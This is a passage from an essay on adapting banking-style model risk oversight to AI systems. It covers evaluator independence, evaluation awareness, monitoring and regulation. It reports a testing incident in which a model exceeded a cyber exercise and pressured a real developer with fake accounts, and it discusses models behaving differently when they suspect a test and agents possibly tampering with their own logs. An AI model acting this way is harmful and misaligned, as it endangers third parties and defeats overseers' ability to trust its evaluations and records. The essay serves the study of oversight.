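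A reviewer can find some important faults without outperforming the system at its task. For example, a hospital's AI system might have an error rate of 5% both for people who have a disease and for people who don't. Among 10,000 patients whose doctors suspect the disease, 1,000 have it. The system correctly flags 950 of them and wrongly flags 450 healthy people, so 68% of its flags are right. The hospital then starts screening the general public, where only 100 in 10,000 people are ill. The system now flags 95 people who are ill and 495 who are healthy, so 16% of its flags are right, although its error rate is still 5%. A reviewer who knows about the screening plan can calculate this drop before screening starts, but even an excellent radiologist may miss it if nobody tells them about the plan.

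Reading the developer's documents can expose a bad assumption in the same way. All the training scans may have come from one make of machine that the hospital doesn't own. If confirmed diagnoses weren't available, the developer may have trained the system to predict what earlier radiologists wrote, and it will have learned their mistakes.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, want firms to review the reward function, the score that an AI agent learns to maximise, as strictly as any other risk policy. They raise the same concern about fraud detection, where a system penalised heavily for missing fraud and hardly at all for false alarms can learn to refuse honest customers, and may refuse some groups more than others. A reviewer can see the imbalance in the penalties even without skill in detecting fraud.

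The argument depends on the hospital eventually learning who was ill. A government that asks an AI system to design a pension reform may never know whether a different plan would have worked better. The worst outcomes may also be too rare to count usefully, since an AI developer hopes never to see a catastrophe, whereas the invented bank expects 395 defaults a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists limited historical data among the obstacles to modelling such risks.

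Without outcomes to check against, reviewers have to judge the reasoning, and they can miss most of the errors if the AI is more capable than they are. Suppose an analysis has 100 steps and five errors, and an expert can follow 80 of the steps. If the errors were spread evenly, the expert would find four. But a capable system probably makes most of its mistakes in the hardest steps. If four of the five errors are in the 20 steps the expert can't follow, the expert finds only one and concludes that the work is nearly free of errors.

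The reasoning an AI system writes down can also mislead people who understand every word. In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had turned on internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

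AISI's researchers then repeated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A reviewer who accepted the model's written reasoning would have concluded that nobody was at risk. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

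Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that current systems are still relatively bad at hiding misconduct from people, and that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in logs and written reasoning. But Rein warns that an AI agent might tamper with the tools that record and display what it does. Unlike a scorecard, which cannot alter the record of who repaid, an agent writes much of the record that reviewers use to judge it. Rein therefore wants developers to treat that record as untrusted and protect the recording tools as they would any critical security system.

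The advantage may be shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties AISI tracks that allow a monitor to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. The bank validator's competence therefore carries over best to tasks where someone other than the AI system records the outcomes.

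### Who can hold back a release

An AI developer's evaluators need incentives and influence for the same reasons a bank's validators do. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 million a day and an evaluator wants another 30 days of tests. The delay would cost the company $300 million, and the benefit may be that an accident doesn't happen. If the evaluator reports to the executive in charge of the launch, the evaluator probably won't get the full 30 days.

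The questions in the 2011 guidance apply to an AI company's evaluators with little change. An outsider would want to know who can delay a release, whom that person reports to, and whether the evaluators' pay depends on the launch date. The best evidence would be a list of models that the company delayed, restricted or retrained because of what its evaluators found.

Developers publish a good deal about their tests. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model it released in November 2026, includes evaluations under the company's own safety policy. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, it also includes a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an outside research organisation. This is evidence of the testers' competence, but weaker evidence of their influence, because a system card describes a model that the company has already decided to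 release. A bank's validation files are better evidence of influence, since they should show which models the validators sent back, but the public never sees them.

Outside evaluators sometimes get more access than a customer would. AISI could test Mythos 5 with safeguards off, and after the incident AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. In banking, such a disagreement almost never becomes public because the law keeps examiners' findings secret.

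AISI was not neutral, since the harm occurred in its own test. But it no longer enables internet access by default in this kind of testing. It made this change because somebody found a fault, which is the kind of evidence the 2011 guidance called for.

Evaluators see less of how developers use AI agents internally. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models, now provide the main oversight of these agents. A bank has a similar problem when its model developers and validators share a language model. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose placing independent evaluators inside AI developers to test their claims about the monitors, including whether they cover every setting where agents work and whether they would catch an agent that had gone rogue. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot.

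An evaluator embedded in an AI company could learn about as much as a bank's own validator does, without being employed by the company. But the evaluator would still need the company's consent to be there, and so would have a reason to avoid displeasing it. A bank examiner can demand files and return the next year without the bank's consent.

### Monitoring a system that may recognise a test

A scorecard gives the same applicant the same score whether a validator or a loan officer runs it. Bank testing relies completely on this consistency, though the guidance never mentions it. The assumption may not hold for an AI model that suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

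An agent's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm if it behaves the same either way. But suppose it breaks a rule in 2% of the tasks it thinks are real and 0.5% of those it thinks are tests. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation tasks and 10% of real ones, evaluators will measure a violation rate of 0.65%, while the rate in real use will be 1.85%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluators' estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

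Anthropic's own audit suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes affects what it does. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, and a developer could start to address it by running each scenario with and without the obvious signs of a test and comparing the results.

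Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A good result deserves more caution because it is reassuring only if the model would have behaved as well without suspecting a test, and real use is the best place to check that.

Frequent change is another obstacle. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the 2011 guidance implicitly assumed a validated model would stay stable between reviews. They describe a hypothetical trading model that retrains every month. If the firm reviewed the model once a year, it would use eleven unvalidated versions between reviews.

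One proposed alarm works without access to the inside of the system. It uses the covariance between costs and decisions, which measures how much the two move together. Suppose an agent buys electricity for a factory at a price that is equally likely to be $2 or $4 a unit. When reviewers approved it, the agent bought 80 units at the low price and 60 at the high one. To get the covariance, multiply each price's difference from the average price by the matching purchase's difference from the average purchase, then take the mean. The result is −10. If the agent later buys 72 units at the low price and 68 at the high one, the covariance is −2.

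For a simple linear rule like this one, the agent gains half the size of the covariance by responding to the price, so the gain has fallen from $5 a purchase to $1. Reviewers can see that the agent's behavior has changed without knowing how much electricity it ought to buy, but they still have to find out why. The factory may have become less flexible, or prices may have varied less, which would also shrink the covariance.

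Detecting a problem helps only if someone acts on it. Rein cites a case at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 more actions in that time. TD Bank's staff waited years for an answer, but the bank's software wasn't choosing new actions in the meantime.

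Banks also have capital to absorb the losses that monitoring fails to prevent. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent, so they propose limiting what an agent can do instead. A hospital, for example, can't hold a reserve that reverses a missed diagnosis. Nagaraj and Lee also argue that removing a dangerous ability protects against every stronger attacker who comes later, while detection has to keep improving as attackers do. If they are right, people who oversee agents should devote a larger share of their effort to permissions than a bank devotes to limits on a scorecard.

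### What the NIST framework and the EU AI Act borrow

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the best-known American framework for AI oversight, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. It is voluntary and covers any kind of organisation. A companion playbook recommends "effective challenge", which it describes as questioning by experts with the authority and stature to make changes. The EU AI Act of 2024 is law, and most of its duties on human oversight and monitoring apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment.

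| Part of the bank regime | NIST framework | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Involve assessors who did not build the system | For most listed uses, the provider checks its own system |
| Authority to act | Experts able to change the design | Overseers able to override or stop the system |
| Monitoring in use | Plan for monitoring, appeals and overrides | Provider collects and analyses performance data for the system's whole life |
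| Evidence that human oversight helps | Assess and document oversight processes | Competent, trained overseers, but no required trial of their results |

NIST's guidance is closer in spirit to the bank regime, but it is voluntary. The Act has more force, and its article on human oversight is mostly about the system's user, who must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, and overrule it. Green found nearly the same three requirements in policies on "meaningful" oversight and considered them either unhelpful or very hard to achieve. Green was criticising the 2021 draft of the Act, which banned few uses outright and did not require public approval or an advance trial of people working with the algorithm. The final text requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is an improvement, but it does not test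 whether those overseers improve decisions.

Under the Act as adopted, most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring.

The Act's article on post-market monitoring comes closer to what banks do, except that it assigns the monitoring to the provider, which has a commercial interest in the system. There is a good statistical reason for this, because a provider can combine data from many users and detect changes too small for any one of them to notice. Suppose 50 hospitals each use the AI system on 1,000 patients a year, and its error rate rises from 5% to 5.5% at all of them. Each hospital expects 50 errors and gets about 55, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all 50 hospitals, the provider expects 2,500 errors and gets about 2,750, which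 is about five standard deviations above the expected number.

But if one hospital replaces its scanner and its errors double from 50 to 100, the provider's total rises only to 2,550, about one standard deviation above normal. The problem would be clear in the hospital's own count. To catch both kinds of change, the provider has to look at each hospital's results as well as the total, and the hospitals have to record which diagnoses turned out to be wrong.
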